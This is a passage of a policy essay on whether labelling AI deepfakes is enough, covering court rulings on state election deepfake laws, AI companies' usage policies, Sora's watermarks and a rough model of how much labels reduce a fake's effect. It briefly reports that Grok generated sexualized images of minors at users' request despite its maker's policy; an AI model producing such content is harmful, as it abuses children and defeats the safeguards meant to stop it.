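In the free-speech case, though, the evidence that the law covered satirists is also evidence that some viewers needed a label. California argued that obvious parody was outside the law because nobody would take it for an authentic record. The plaintiffs had to show that the law did threaten them, and the court agreed that ordinary people had mistaken their videos for real ones. In Minnesota, a federal judge reached the opposite conclusion about Kohls. FindLaw reports her ruling that nobody would mistake his works, which were obvious parodies, for authentic ones, so he had no standing to challenge that state's ban. The ban remains in force while litigation continues. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reports that an appeals court refused to suspend it because another challenger, a state legislator, had waited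 16 months to ask.

Hawaii's Act 191 prohibited deceptive election media unless they carried a disclaimer, with no exception for satire. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026) reports that a federal judge held the law unconstitutional in January 2026. The state had argued that satire, by definition, cannot convince a reasonable viewer. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii (2026) was not persuaded, noting that people had mistaken articles by the Babylon Bee, one of the plaintiffs, for news and that fact-checkers had checked them. The other plaintiff planned to publish images including one of a lifelike governor holding a sign that read "Satire and parody require labels."

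California's AB 2839 did exempt satire, but only if it was labeled, and the court found that disclosure condition too burdensome. Wiley is therefore not quite right about California when it attributes the downfall of both laws to their failure to exempt satire. The same judge struck down a companion law, AB 2655, which would have required platforms to remove election deepfakes that users reported, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). These are trial court decisions, which do not bind judges elsewhere, and the order on AB 2839 protects only the three plaintiffs from enforcement.

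European law lets the publisher of an evidently satirical deepfake disclose it in any appropriate manner that does not spoil the work. The European Commission interprets "evidently" strictly and excludes anything whose nature might be unclear to the audience. This makes sense, since obvious satire needs a label least, but it gives little help to deadpan satirists, whose work depends on being briefly plausible. If they make the label prominent enough for everyone to notice, it weakens the effect, but a less noticeable label leaves some viewers fooled. For satire of powerful people, there is a good case for accepting that some viewers will be fooled, especially where the false belief would be silly rather than harmful.

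### Three labelled fakes

Viewers who see Kohls's own "parody" label on his video learn that the recording is fake and that Harris didn't say these things, whereas an "AI-generated" label would tell them only that the recording is fake. The parody label doesn't remove the ridicule of a presidential candidate or the unlicensed copying of her voice, but people who seek high office have to put up with both. Disclosure therefore makes the video acceptable, except for anyone who saw it in Musk's post and took it seriously, which is a reason to put the label where a repost will carry it.

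Suppose someone makes a realistic sexual video of Harris and prints "AI-generated, this never happened" across every frame. No label could be clearer, and nobody need be deceived. The video is still unacceptable, because she did not consent to it and her candidacy gives the public no claim to see her in that way. Labeling changes neither fact, so a rule that allows AI content on condition of disclosure should not allow this kind.

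The Talarico ad falls between them. The NRSC might call it satire, since the fake Talarico makes the real one look ridiculous. Even so, it would probably not qualify for the lighter labelling duty in the EU. When content both informs and entertains, the Commission gives priority to the informative side, and the ad is presented as telling voters what Talarico wrote. But if the ad carried a readable notice separating his posts from everything the NRSC invented, a viewer who understood the notice would see a hostile performance of a candidate's own words. An actor dressed as Talarico could have given the same performance, and few people would have called it more than ordinary rough politics.

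Even that notice would not restore the context of the post about radicalized white men. The NRSC could have left that context out of a plain text ad just as easily, so disclosing the use of AI would not correct the omission.

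## What AI companies permit on condition of disclosure

AI companies set their own limits on deceptive content in usage policies, the rules people accept when they start using a service. These policies can be stricter than election law because the First Amendment restricts governments rather than private companies. A company can refuse to serve every political campaign, and can close an account without a court order.

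Some clauses in AI companies' policies allow an otherwise forbidden fake if the user discloses it. Others require both disclosure and something else, usually the consent of the person imitated. A third group forbids certain content even if it is clearly labeled. Most companies use more than one of these approaches.

### Where disclosure is enough

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy*, last modified on 17 December 2024, comes closest to a pure disclosure condition. It forbids users to impersonate anyone, living or dead, "without explicit disclosure, in order to deceive". A user breaks this clause only by both omitting the disclosure and intending to deceive, so someone who includes a notice but hopes nobody will read it seems to comply.

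The clause leaves unclear whether a label with explicit wording counts as "explicit" disclosure if it is hard to see, as the NRSC's "AI GENERATED" label was. A separate ban on "other deceptive actions" might still cover a labelled fake whose maker plainly meant to fool people. Google has kept the disclosure condition through at least one rewrite of the policy. An earlier version of its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* has the same words, and Google's *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* presents the later update as simpler language with no new rules or change in enforcement.

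Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since 12 November, has a narrower exemption. It prohibits using Anthropic's model, Claude, to impersonate real individuals in order to mislead an audience about where content came from, but permits "clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction". A realistic imitation of a bank's press release is none of these, so the exemption doesn't cover it, although a clear label would still be evidence that the author did not mean to mislead anyone.

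Anthropic's policy sets another disclosure condition in its election rules, which bar content that falsely appears to come from a real candidate, including "synthetic media not disclosed as synthetic". This implies that disclosed synthetic media may be acceptable. But the next clause bars false or misleading information about candidates and makes no exception for disclosure. A campaign might ask Claude for a script in which a fake Talarico reads his genuine posts and adds "So true, so true", then use another company's software to turn it into a clearly labelled video. With the label, the video would comply with the ban on undisclosed synthetic media, but the invented remark could still break the ban on misleading information unless viewers also learned that Talarico never made it.

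Anthropic's June 2024 policy barred impersonation "without consent or legal right", so the exception then depended on permission. OpenAI has moved in the opposite direction.

### How OpenAI dropped its label option

The February 2023 version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* required products that simulated another person to have either that person's explicit consent or a clear label reading "simulated" or "parody". Chatbots that depicted historical public figures needed neither. The rule applied to products, such as an app for chatting with an imitation celebrity, so the developer had to add the label.

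This rule required either consent or a label, so an actor who had refused permission had no grounds for complaint under it if the word "simulated" appeared on screen.

OpenAI has since removed the option, and its changelog does not record when or why. The rule that replaced it was already in OpenAI's *Usage policies* as printed on 3 October 2025. The current version, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), took effect on 20 November and forbids using someone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity".

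In 2023 a developer only had to attach a clear label. Users are now responsible for the result, so a label that most viewers miss is a poor defence. Users can't be sure beforehand what label will be enough, and neither can campaigns under the Texas and Maryland bans.

OpenAI lists its likeness rule under privacy, but the rule requires consent only where authenticity is in doubt. An advertiser who used a plainly labelled copy of an actor's voice without consent might therefore not break it. OpenAI lists its bans on deceit and impersonation separately, under a heading about people's ability to make decisions about their own lives and communities. The impersonation ban has no exception for labels, so it could apply to the advertiser if an openly artificial imitation counts as impersonation.

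OpenAI has also set different rules for different products. As of August 2025, OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* forbade users to edit pictures of real people without those people's explicit consent. Yet ChatGPT's image generator could often depict public figures from a written description, and figures who objected had to fill in a form. The Sora app barred depictions of public figures when NewsGuard tested it that autumn.

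### Disclosure and consent together

OpenAI's Prompt-to-Voice service lets developers create synthetic voices from written descriptions. Under OpenAI's *Service terms*, customers who use it "must clearly disclose that generated speech is AI-generated" and may not reproduce anyone's voice without express consent. A label can't replace consent here, although it could under the 2023 policy.

SpaceXSI, which makes the chatbot Grok and was called xAI until recently, also requires more than disclosure. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), effective 14 August, forbids "not being transparent regarding your use of AI". It separately forbids deceptive impersonation and portraying a person in a false light. A user who labels a video as AI-generated could still break the false-light rule, for example by falsely showing a colleague stealing from the till.

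xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) advised users to "be transparent and disclose your use of AI assistance", as applicable. The 2026 version replaces this advice with a stricter but less clear prohibition. Most of its examples, such as phishing and fake accounts, concern fraud, so it is uncertain whether merely posting an unlabelled AI picture would count.

### Fakes that platforms ban even with a label

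Video platforms have been more explicit than AI companies about the limits of labels. YouTube's *Impersonation policy* tells creators to disclose content that AI generated or meaningfully altered, and adds that disclosure "is not a free pass to impersonate". It forbids, for example, using AI to make a famous person appear to endorse a product, or combining an AI voice with false metadata to pass off a fake speech as real. YouTube also considers whether the material is parody or satire and whether it features public officials, so it can allow political mockery.

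TikTok (2024) required labels on realistic AI-generated scenes and people in its April rules, but banned some content "even when appropriately labeled". This included fake crisis events, fake authoritative sources and certain fakes of public figures. TikTok's *Supporting responsible, transparent AI-generated content* mentions public figures who falsely appear to endorse something, receive an endorsement or suffer bullying. TikTok's reason was that such content could mislead viewers about real events.

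A ban can protect people who would otherwise see a copy without its label, but only if the platform recognizes the fake. The synthetic nuclear explosion spread on TikTok in 2025 even though it seems to be the kind of content that TikTok had banned.

TikTok has since broadened its wording. MediaPost's *TikTok Takes Clearer Stance Against AI Misinformation* reports that the revised rule bars content that is "misleading about matters of public importance or harmful to individuals", whether or not it is labeled. Creators may find this harder to apply than the old list, because they have to judge what is misleading and important. An older rule in TikTok's *Integrity and Authenticity* barred synthetic likenesses of young people and private adults, but protected public figures mainly against fake endorsements.

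TikTok rejects or restricts ads with undisclosed AI content, except for insignificant edits such as changes in brightness, according to its *Misleading and false content*. It also bars misuse of a public figure's likeness without permission, so an advertiser who labels a celebrity's AI-generated likeness still needs permission to use it.

In 2024, X merged its policies on impersonation, spam, scams and other inauthentic activity into a single policy on authenticity without changing their wording, according to X Corp.'s *California Terms of Service Report*. Unlike TikTok, X did not require creators to label realistic AI content as of August 2026.

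### Uses that companies forbid outright

The policies agree most about sexual images. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and SpaceXSI all forbid using their tools to make intimate images of others without consent, and none makes an exception for labelled ones. SpaceXSI's policy mentions "undressing or nudifying real persons".

Banning users from making certain content doesn't guarantee that the product will refuse to make it. In January 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* reported that Grok had made sexualized images of minors at users' request and published them on X. This apparently violated xAI's policy, which already prohibited sexualizing children. The company's own software had posted the images on a platform it ran, so it did not have to find out what customers had done elsewhere.

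OpenAI also forbids using its services for political campaigning, so a campaign couldn't use them to make something like the Talarico ad, even with a perfect label and the candidate's permission. The ban is simpler to apply than a disclosure condition because OpenAI doesn't have to know whether the finished ad carries a label, but it also excludes campaigns that would label their ads honestly.

ElevenLabs, which makes voice-cloning software, tightened its rules after somebody used its product to imitate Joe Biden in a robocall to New Hampshire voters in January 2024. GZERO Media's *Hello yes this is Scott's AI voice speaking* reports that the company banned the account responsible and changed its policy on public figures the next month. By the end of 2024 it had prohibited political campaigning and the impersonation of candidates, according to Plushcap's *An update on our preparation for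 elections*. It also began blocking attempts to generate certain politicians' voices, a system it called "No-Go" Voices. The blocking happens before the audio exists, so it doesn't depend on a label or on the user's good faith.

Anthropic once had a broad ban on campaigning too. In its 2025 *Usage policy update*, which announced its previous policy, Anthropic said it was narrowing its political restrictions to deceptive and disruptive uses to avoid obstructing legitimate research and writing. The 2026 policy also drops a ban on targeting voters with personal data, according to Rijo's (2026) comparison of the two texts in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*.

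According to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), the company gathered its rules on covert influence into a new section because state media, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites. The section forbids people to hide who sponsors a message or how many people really hold a view. Disclosing the use of AI wouldn't prevent this deception, because a hundred fake reviews could each be labeled "AI-generated" and readers still wouldn't know that one company had ordered them all.

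### Who has to disclose, and who can check

Most of these rules make a person or business outside the company that wrote them responsible for disclosure. The table lists the main ones, and its third column is inferred from where each company's service ends.

| Rule | Who must disclose | What the company can observe | What may follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google: impersonation | The user | Prompts and output, and the post if it is on YouTube | The policy names no penalty |
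| Anthropic: synthetic media of candidates | The user | Requests and answers, but not the published version | A warning, limits, suspension or termination |
| Anthropic: consumer chatbots | The business that runs the chatbot | The chatbot itself, if staff open it | The same |
| OpenAI: Prompt-to-Voice | The developer | Requests and audio, and the product if it is public | Loss of access or other penalties |
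| SpaceXSI: transparency about AI | The user or developer | Prompts to Grok, and posts on X | Suspension or termination |
| YouTube: AI content | The creator | The video, but not always its origin | Removal of a channel set up to impersonate |
| TikTok: AI ads | The advertiser | The ad, but not always its origin | Rejection or restriction of the ad |

A company that only generates content usually can't see whether anyone labels it. A customer who wants a speech in Talarico's voice makes the same request whether they plan to publish it as parody or pass it off as real. A platform can see whether a post has a label but may not know that the post needs one. Google and SpaceXSI run both generators and platforms, so they can more easily compare what their tools made with what people posted, at least on their own sites.

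Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that the company analysed 250,000 conversations from one week and found requests that broke its election rules in about 0.002 percent. If the percentage refers to the whole sample, that is about five conversations. This is good evidence that few people openly ask Claude for forbidden election content. However, a generator's records can't show which harmless-looking requests led to deception later, when somebody left off the label.

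Enforcement actions are also rare compared with the number of users. In an earlier account of a year with many elections, Anthropic reported about 100 election-related actions worldwide, including warnings and some bans for repeat violators. According to its help page *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for misuse.

Companies that can't see whether users follow their rules may act on weaker evidence. Rijo notes that Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed it to restrict users if it learned they had broken the rules, whereas the new policy allows it to do so if it suspects they may have. This makes it easier for Anthropic to stop a deceptive user before the content spreads, but also more likely to restrict satirists by mistake, since it may not see their labels. OpenAI and ElevenLabs let users appeal enforcement decisions.

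The duty to disclose a chatbot is much easier to check. Anthropic requires any consumer chatbot built on Claude to disclose that it is an AI, either at the start of each session or in the product's interface. The notice doesn't have to name Claude. Anyone can open the chatbot and see whether the notice is there.

### A built-in mark and a promise

When a product adds a mark itself, the company can check for the mark before the user receives the file. A user's promise to disclose takes effect only when the user publishes, and people who want to deceive have the most reason to break it.

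A company can program its generator to label footage as AI-made, but it can't know how each customer will present that footage. Customers who promise to disclose can be more specific. The person who posts a fake speech can explain that the politician never gave it, which is more useful to viewers than a logo.

Companies depend more on promises when the output is text, because text has no place for a logo and loses any file metadata when someone copies it. In *Identifiers of AI-generated material*, an early statement about marking AI output, Anthropic said that Claude produced only text. The company pointed to its usage rules and to classifiers, programs that check users' prompts for violations.

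SpaceXSI's 2026 policy forbids users to strip, alter or circumvent watermarks and provenance metadata. The company can therefore close the account of someone who openly says they removed a logo, but it will rarely see the removal itself, because any editing program can do it. It would also be unfair to blame users when a platform's processing strips the metadata from their uploads.

Programming interfaces (APIs) let developers build other companies' models into their own products, which adds another party to the chain. OpenAI makes the developer responsible for the conduct of the product's users. A developer who builds an app on Prompt-to-Voice can put a spoken notice in every recording, so that the disclosure is built in. If the developer only copies the disclosure duty into the app's terms, disclosure depends on a second promise, made by users OpenAI has never dealt with.

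ElevenLabs' *Prohibited Use Policy* (2026), updated on 9 October, covers people who use its voices through a reseller or another company's app, as well as software that customers run offline or on their own devices by written agreement. ElevenLabs treats attempted violations as violations and lets people report unauthorized use of their voice. Reports matter most for offline use, because the company may have no record of what customers generate and may first learn about a cloned voice from the person whose voice was cloned.

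Companies have even less control over open-weight models. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* bans impersonation "without explicit disclosure", probably as standard wording, since it covers medical models that people are unlikely to use for deepfakes. If the same clause governed a downloadable video generator, Google could withdraw permission from someone who broke it, but it couldn't see the videos or take back the copy.

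### Exemptions

Several companies reserve the right to relax their conditions. Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic work, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. OpenAI may approve otherwise prohibited uses for particular partners, and Anthropic may adjust its restrictions in contracts with governments if it judges the safeguards adequate. Such exceptions can be reasonable, since a documentary about deepfakes might need to show one without a notice for a few seconds. But outsiders usually can't tell who has received an exception or on what conditions.

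Anthropic has also removed a disclosure duty. Its previous policy classed automatically generated content for publication as a high-risk use, which required human review and a disclosure that AI was involved. Rijo found that this category is absent from the new list. The new list therefore doesn't require a news site to tell readers that Claude wrote its articles, though the site still may not invent a human author to mislead them. Anthropic describes most of its changes as clarifications, but this one looks substantive. The new list concentrates on advice and decisions that affect particular people, such as a medical diagnosis or a refused loan. Anyone who receives such advice must be told that AI helped to produce it, but disclosure alone isn't enough here either, because a qualified person must review the advice first.

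### Sora's two kinds of file

Sora's exemption was easier for users to get, because they could buy it. When OpenAI launched Sora 2 in September 2025, it promised that all videos would contain C2PA metadata and, at launch, a visible watermark. But subscribers to the $200-a-month Pro plan could download videos without the watermark.

Film-makers have a good reason to want video without a logo, and an automatic logo would ruin many harmless projects. But being able to pay $200 doesn't show what a customer intends to do, and no political campaign or criminal group would find the price a serious obstacle. OpenAI could have asked customers to state their purpose or required them to add their own notice. Either would at least have secured a promise from the customer in place of the logo.

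The metadata should have let platforms label videos that had no logo. Soon after the launch, however, a user tested downloads from the Sora website with the official Content Credentials checker and C2PA's own software. The tools found signed metadata in the Pro videos without the logo, but none in the ordinary videos with it. If the test was right, OpenAI was giving each downloaded video only one of the two marks, although it had promised both.

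The Washington Post's experiment in October 2025 gives some contrary evidence, because its reporters confirmed that their Sora video contained Content Credentials before they uploaded it. The two findings could both be right if the reporters' file had no logo, or if OpenAI changed its process between the tests. Neither test covered more than a few files, so they can't establish how often the promised metadata was missing.

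Whether a file had metadata would have mattered most for ordinary users' videos. If someone cropped or painted over the logo on a file without metadata, the video would have had no mark that a platform could readily detect. Metadata would have mattered less for skilled deceivers, who could remove it as easily as the logo.

The Sora app became unavailable on 26 April 2026, according to OpenAI's notice on *Sora 2 is here* (2025). Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* that the company decided in March to close the app because it used too much computing power, so the closure is not evidence that OpenAI had lost confidence in its watermarks. People can still repost the videos they downloaded, with whatever marks remain on them. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reports that the company wants to bring the product back. If it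 does, it will have to decide again whether customers can pay to remove the logo.

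## When a disclosure condition is enough: an estimate and a test for policies

When an AI company permits a realistic fake on condition of disclosure, it relies on a platform to show a label, viewers to notice it, and the label to change what they believe. The company mostly doesn't control these steps. Researchers have measured them separately, and multiplying their results gives a rough estimate of how much of a fake's influence a disclosure removes.

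### A rough estimate

Let *s* be the share of viewings in which a label appears, *n* the share of those viewings in which the viewer notices it, and *r* the share of the fake's effect on belief that survives a noticed label. Labels then help in a fraction *sn* of all viewings, and in those they remove 1 − *r* of the effect. Compared with a fake that nobody labelled, the effect left across the whole audience is

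$$1-s\,n\,(1-r).$$

The audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues gives an *s* of 0.33 for deepfakes on risky topics. In the New York University study of campaign ads, as many as 37 percent of participants did not recall seeing any language about AI, according to Engadget, which gives an *n* of 0.63. The guilt ratings in Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment give an *r* of 0.37, though the larger hit-and-run experiments point to a value nearer 0.6.

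With these figures, about 21 percent of viewers (0.33 × 0.63) learn from a label that a deepfake is AI-generated. The median deepfake in the audit had 160,000 views. If each view came from a different person, about 33,000 people would learn this from a label and about 127,000 would not. The table repeats the calculation using the 61 percent of fresh files that platforms labelled in the upload test as the labelling rate, and then using a rate of 100 percent.

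| Viewings with a label | Viewers informed | Not informed, out of 160,000 | Effect left if *r* = 0.37 | Effect left if *r* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 21% | 127,000 | 87% | 92% |
| 61% | 38% | 99,000 | 76% | 85% |
| 100% | 63% | 59,000 | 60% | 75% |

Platforms have the most room to improve these results. Labelling every deepfake would triple the reduction in the first row, whereas getting every viewer to notice the existing labels would increase it by only about 60 percent. But once the marks are gone, a platform can label more fakes only by guessing, and wrong guesses do harm. When Clark and Lewandowsky also put their specific warning on an undoctored version of the confession video, the share of people who thought the official guilty because of the video fell from 90 to 66 percent. That drop is about 60 percent as large as the one for the fake, so a mistaken label could considerably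 help a guilty politician.

### How far to trust the figures

The three numbers come from different populations: social media posts in 2026, Americans watching campaign ads in 2024, and Americans judging a fictional official in 2023. Each also measures something slightly different from the quantity in the formula.

The 33 percent is a share of posts, not views. The audited deepfakes had a mean of 8 million views and a median of 160,000, so a few drew most of the audience, and the true *s* depends mainly on whether those few had labels. Some of the labels were also in collapsed descriptions that few people open.

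The 63 percent figure measures recall in a study, not how often people notice a label in a feed. Participants watched two ads because researchers had asked them to, as Brennen explained to Marketplace. The figure may be a little low for the study itself, since "as many as 37 percent" suggests that other groups did better. The Michigan disclaimer also never mentions AI, so people could have read it and truthfully reported seeing no language about AI. For ordinary scrolling, the figure is more likely to be much too high. A rough estimate is that 11 percent of people notice the caption under a news picture. If they notice labels at the same rate, labels on a third of viewings would inform about 6,000 of the 160,000 viewers and leave 98 percent of the effect.

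The values of *r* come from attentive people who read explicit warnings. Clark and Lewandowsky began their second experiment with 338 people and dropped the 49 who could not answer a question about the video. Spearing and colleagues point out that real warnings are often subtler than theirs and may therefore have less effect.

Simple multiplication also ignores how the steps depend on one another. The most damaging fakes are probably the most likely to lose their labels, because their makers have the most reason to remove the labels. People who notice a label may be the ones who already had doubts, so the label changes their beliefs less. Both patterns would make the formula overestimate how much labels help.

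One omission works in the other direction, because some of the 127,000 people whom no label informs will spot the fake themselves or read a comment that exposes it. The formula estimates what labels add to those defences, and 87 percent is better read as "most of the effect" than as a measurement.

### When a label can change the decision

Suppose that a fake has some benefit *B*, such as a good joke or a useful lesson, and that an unlabelled copy would do harm *H* in proportion to its effect on belief. Without a disclosure condition, permission does more good than harm if *B* is greater than *H*. With one, it does so if

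$$B>\big[1-s\,n\,(1-r)\big]\,H.$$

In the first row of the table, the bracket is 0.87, so the disclosure condition changes the decision only for fakes whose benefit is between 87 and 100 percent of the harm they would do unlabelled. Fakes with a larger benefit are acceptable anyway, and those with a smaller one remain unacceptable even if labelled. If every copy had a label, the range would start at 60 percent, which still excludes any fake that would do twice as much harm as good without a label.

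Nobody can measure benefits and harms this precisely, and a label removes none of the harm of a sexual deepfake, because that harm doesn't depend on viewers believing it is real. The calculation is still useful because it shows how little a label can reduce the harm from a dangerous fake. If a company would be alarmed to see a video circulating without its label, the user's promise to add one should not reassure it much.

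### Honest users and deceivers

An average labelling rate hides a large difference between users. Suppose half of the people who post deepfakes are honest and half mean to deceive, and labels appear on 60 percent of the honest fakes and 6 percent of the deceptive ones. The average is 33 percent, as in the audit. With the same *n* and an *r* of 0.37, labels leave 76 percent of the effect of the honest fakes and 98 percent of the effect of the deceptive ones.

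The 60 and 6 are invented, but there is some evidence for a gap. Among the 43 deepfakes on risky topics, Rijsbosch and colleagues found only one whose creator had mentioned AI in the caption. Writing "made with AI" takes a few seconds and no technical skill, so forgetfulness alone seems unlikely to explain why almost nobody did it. But the omissions don't prove bad intent. Some people had probably reposted a video without knowing where it came from, and others may have thought that a platform label was enough.

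A disclosure condition is a good rule for honest users. They know what it requires, can follow it with little effort, and keep a tool that a ban would take away. They can put a readable label in the picture itself, so that no platform has to detect it, and can explain which parts they invented. Then *s* is close to 1 in their original posts, although copies may still lose the label.

People who intend to deceive can agree to the same condition and then break it. Someone willing to fake a confession is unlikely to hesitate to make a false promise about a caption. The condition does make it easier to punish them later, because a moderator can see whether a label is missing but has to infer an intention to deceive. Punishment helps if the owner values the account and the company finds the post, but many people may have watched it by then.

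A company usually can't tell whether someone requesting a fake will label it. Suppose that 95 of every 100 people who want a certain kind of fake would label it faithfully. Whether to permit it still depends heavily on what the other five could do with an unlabelled copy. The risk of five misleading clips wouldn't justify refusing the other 95 people if the clips showed a dog riding a bicycle, but it might if they showed a candidate making a convincing confession.

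### The test without the label

This suggests a rule for policies: judge the output as it would appear without its label. "Label" should include anything a stranger can remove without remaking the content, such as lettering in a corner, a caption, metadata, a platform's notice or an opening title card. The drawing style, the setting and the characters' words stay because they are part of the content.

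The DEFIANCE Act would apply this rule to realistic sexual fakes if it became law, since it disregards any accompanying label. Rijsbosch and colleagues used a similar method, but to measure the labelling of deepfakes. They decided whether each post was a deepfake before considering any AI notice inside it, because otherwise they would have excluded well-labelled deepfakes from the group they were studying.

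Four considerations matter most when applying the test to content in general. The first is whether the output is realistic enough that an inexperienced viewer who watches it once at normal speed would take it for a recording. The second is whether the output shows an identifiable real person, who could lose a job, an election or a reputation over something that never happened. A fake without such a person can still be dangerous, as the synthetic nuclear explosion was, so this consideration adds weight but isn't a requirement.

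The third is how severe the harm would be and whether anyone could reverse it. People who briefly believe that a celebrity has bought a castle lose nothing, and a correction fixes the mistake. But an apology or correction cannot return savings that a customer has sent to a swindler or undo the result of an election.

The last consideration is timing, which affects how much a correction can achieve. Before a November election, fact-checkers have months to debunk a fake that appears in March, but perhaps only hours if it appears the day before the vote. A platform can take the date into account because it makes its decision at the time somebody posts. A company that only generates content can't rely on the date, since a customer can save a file in March and publish it in November.

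These considerations lead to one of three decisions. If an unlabelled copy would fool hardly anyone or do no real harm, the company can permit the content without conditions. If it would mislead people in a minor or easily corrected way, disclosure is a reasonable condition. If it would be convincing and could do serious harm that nobody could undo in time, the company should refuse, or require a change to the content that would remain in an unlabelled copy.

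### Three requests

Suppose a user asks for a realistic video of a named candidate admitting to a bribe, with "AI-generated" along the bottom. The company should refuse, because without the label the video looks like evidence that a real person committed a crime. The harm is severe, and it may be irreversible if the video spreads just before a vote.

Clark and Lewandowsky's results allow a rough estimate of how many people a fake would still mislead. The fake confession led 86.5 percent of unwarned viewers and 47 percent of those who had read the specific warning to think the official guilty. If labels appeared on a third of viewings and 63 percent of viewers noticed them, about 78 percent of the audience would think him guilty. If labels appeared on every viewing, about 62 percent would. The true percentages could be quite different for a real candidate, because voters know more about him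 than participants knew about a fictional official. But they would have to be far lower to make the request acceptable.

The answer might change if the candidate had really confessed. A video that re-enacts a court transcript word for word would mislead viewers into thinking the footage was real, but it would not mislead them about the bribe. The company would have to check the transcript, and a tone of voice or a smirk could still add something false. Using an actor or simply reading the transcript aloud would carry less risk.

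Another user wants a satirical cartoon in which a senator with an enormous head auctions off a national park to a talking oil barrel. Nobody will mistake it for a recording, with or without a label, so the company can permit it unconditionally, even though it ridicules a real senator who would hate it.

A company should check the soundtrack separately, because if the cartoon uses a convincing copy of the senator's voice, someone can extract the audio and circulate it as a leaked phone call. An exaggerated impression would avoid this without weakening the joke much. A cartoon style also doesn't make every message harmless. Rijsbosch and colleagues saw plenty of content that was not a deepfake under the EU's definition but could still do harm, such as clearly stylised depictions of politicians. A cartoon that announces the wrong polling date can keep people from voting, and a company should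 judge it under its rules on false information, where neither the style nor an AI label is much of a defence.

A bank asks for a training video in which a caller poses as a fraud investigator and persuades a customer to move her savings. It has to be realistic, because people who have heard only clumsy scams may not recognize a good one. If the label disappeared, viewers would probably mistake the call for a real scam, but they would still learn accurately how such scams work, and no real person would have lost anything. Disclosure is a sensible condition here, and the bank has good reason to comply.

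The details could still make the request dangerous. If the caller has a real employee's voice, the bank should have that person's consent. If the file contains only the caller's lines, with pauses for the replies, a criminal could use it for fraud by playing it unaltered to a victim. The company can reduce this risk by generating both sides of the conversation as one recording, with an invented bank and no working telephone number.

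Under a pure disclosure condition, all three requests would receive the same answer, because all three users promise a label.

### Alternatives to a label

Refusal is the only alternative that works before the content exists, so it doesn't depend on platforms or viewers. It mainly burdens honest users, while a determined deceiver can turn to another generator. A disclosure condition, however, prevents only 13 percent of the harm on the main estimate, so refusal prevents more if over 13 percent of the harmful requests it turns away are abandoned rather than taken to an equally good tool. For the imaginary deceivers above, whose fakes rarely carry a label, 2 or 3 percent would be enough. Whether that justifies the burden on honest users depends on how dangerous the content is, so refusal suits requests for fake confessions better than requests for fakes of politicians dancing.

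Labelling a digital copy of a person does not address the wrong of making it without their consent. The *NO FAKES Act of 2026*, a bill before the U.S. Congress, would give all individuals the right to authorize realistic digital copies of their voice or appearance. A licence from a living adult would generally have to be in writing, describe the intended uses reasonably specifically and last no more than ten years. Under the version senators introduced in May 2026, disclosing the use of AI or stating that the copy was unauthorized would not be a defence. An individual who published an unauthorized copy would owe at least $5,000 for each work.

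The Senate Judiciary Committee sent an amended version to the full Senate in June, but the bill has not become law. On 30 September, Marsha Blackburn, one of the bill's sponsors, tried to pass what was apparently this measure, but Ted Cruz, a fellow Republican, blocked it (Raw Story, *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor*, 2026).

Consent protects the person shown but not the audience. If a politician authorized a fake video of himself pulling a child from a river, voters who believed it would still be deceived. Consent and disclosure therefore work best together, as in OpenAI's rule for synthetic voices, though requiring consent is unsuitable for political criticism.

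A disclosure can also be part of the performance. A fake senator might introduce himself as a computer-generated copy, or wear a badge that says so in every shot. This is harder to lose than a caption, because a screen recording copies it and an editor can't simply crop it out. A short clip can still leave it out, so the character has to repeat a spoken notice or keep the badge in view. A spoken notice also reaches people who listen without watching, but not those who watch with the sound off.

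MediaScience did not test spoken notices, but its results for continuous text support keeping a disclosure in view. According to TV Technology, ads with continuous text also scored 49 for ad memory, against 36 for unlabeled ads, so advertisers may lose less than they fear. Wording matters as much as placement, since a narrator could repeat a phrase like "dramatic reading" throughout an ad without revealing that AI made the voice.

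A visibly unrealistic style is the hardest kind of disclosure to miss or remove, if it counts as one. Viewers can see that a clay puppet is not the prime minister without reading or remembering anything, and they can see it in every frame of a clip. A deceiver could use another AI model to redraw the puppet as a photorealistic person, but might as well have used that model to make the deepfake from the start. But some honest work needs realism. A cartoon would teach bank customers the words that scammers use, but not how convincing scammers can sound.

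### Film, satire and teaching

An obvious objection is that the test would bar much legitimate work. Films, satirical sketches and lessons depend on an audience that knows what it is watching, and a test that ignores this context may rule them out because a stranger could misuse a clip.

The objection isn't decisive, because the test depends on how much harm would follow as well as on whether the content could fool someone. Most film scenes show invented people, and a clip of a fictional detective being shot leaves nobody with a false belief that matters. The European Commission's guidelines also account for the audience's expectations. Rijsbosch and colleagues note that the guidelines give special effects in films as an example of content unlikely to be a deepfake.

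A rule can reject disclaimers as a defence and still protect this kind of work, as the NO FAKES Act does. It exempts news reports in which the copy is relevant to the story, as well as genuine commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody that are consistent with the public interest. Documentaries and biographical works may portray real people with some fictionalization, unless they create the false impression of an authentic recording in which the person took part. Disclosure still matters under the bill as part of the context, because an honest notice could help a film-maker avoid creating that impression. None of these exemptions covers sexually explicit copies.

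Teachers would have a further exemption, because accredited non-profit educational institutions would not be liable for non-commercial activities. A class is also a small audience with someone present to explain the material, although a student can still post the file.

Many lessons don't need a real person's face. Clark and Lewandowsky studied how a fake confession by an official affects people, which a strict rule might seem to prevent. They invented the official, filmed one actor and swapped in another's face, obtained the actors' consent to publish the images, and told participants the truth afterwards. If someone posted the video without its warning, the confession would still be attributed to an invented person.

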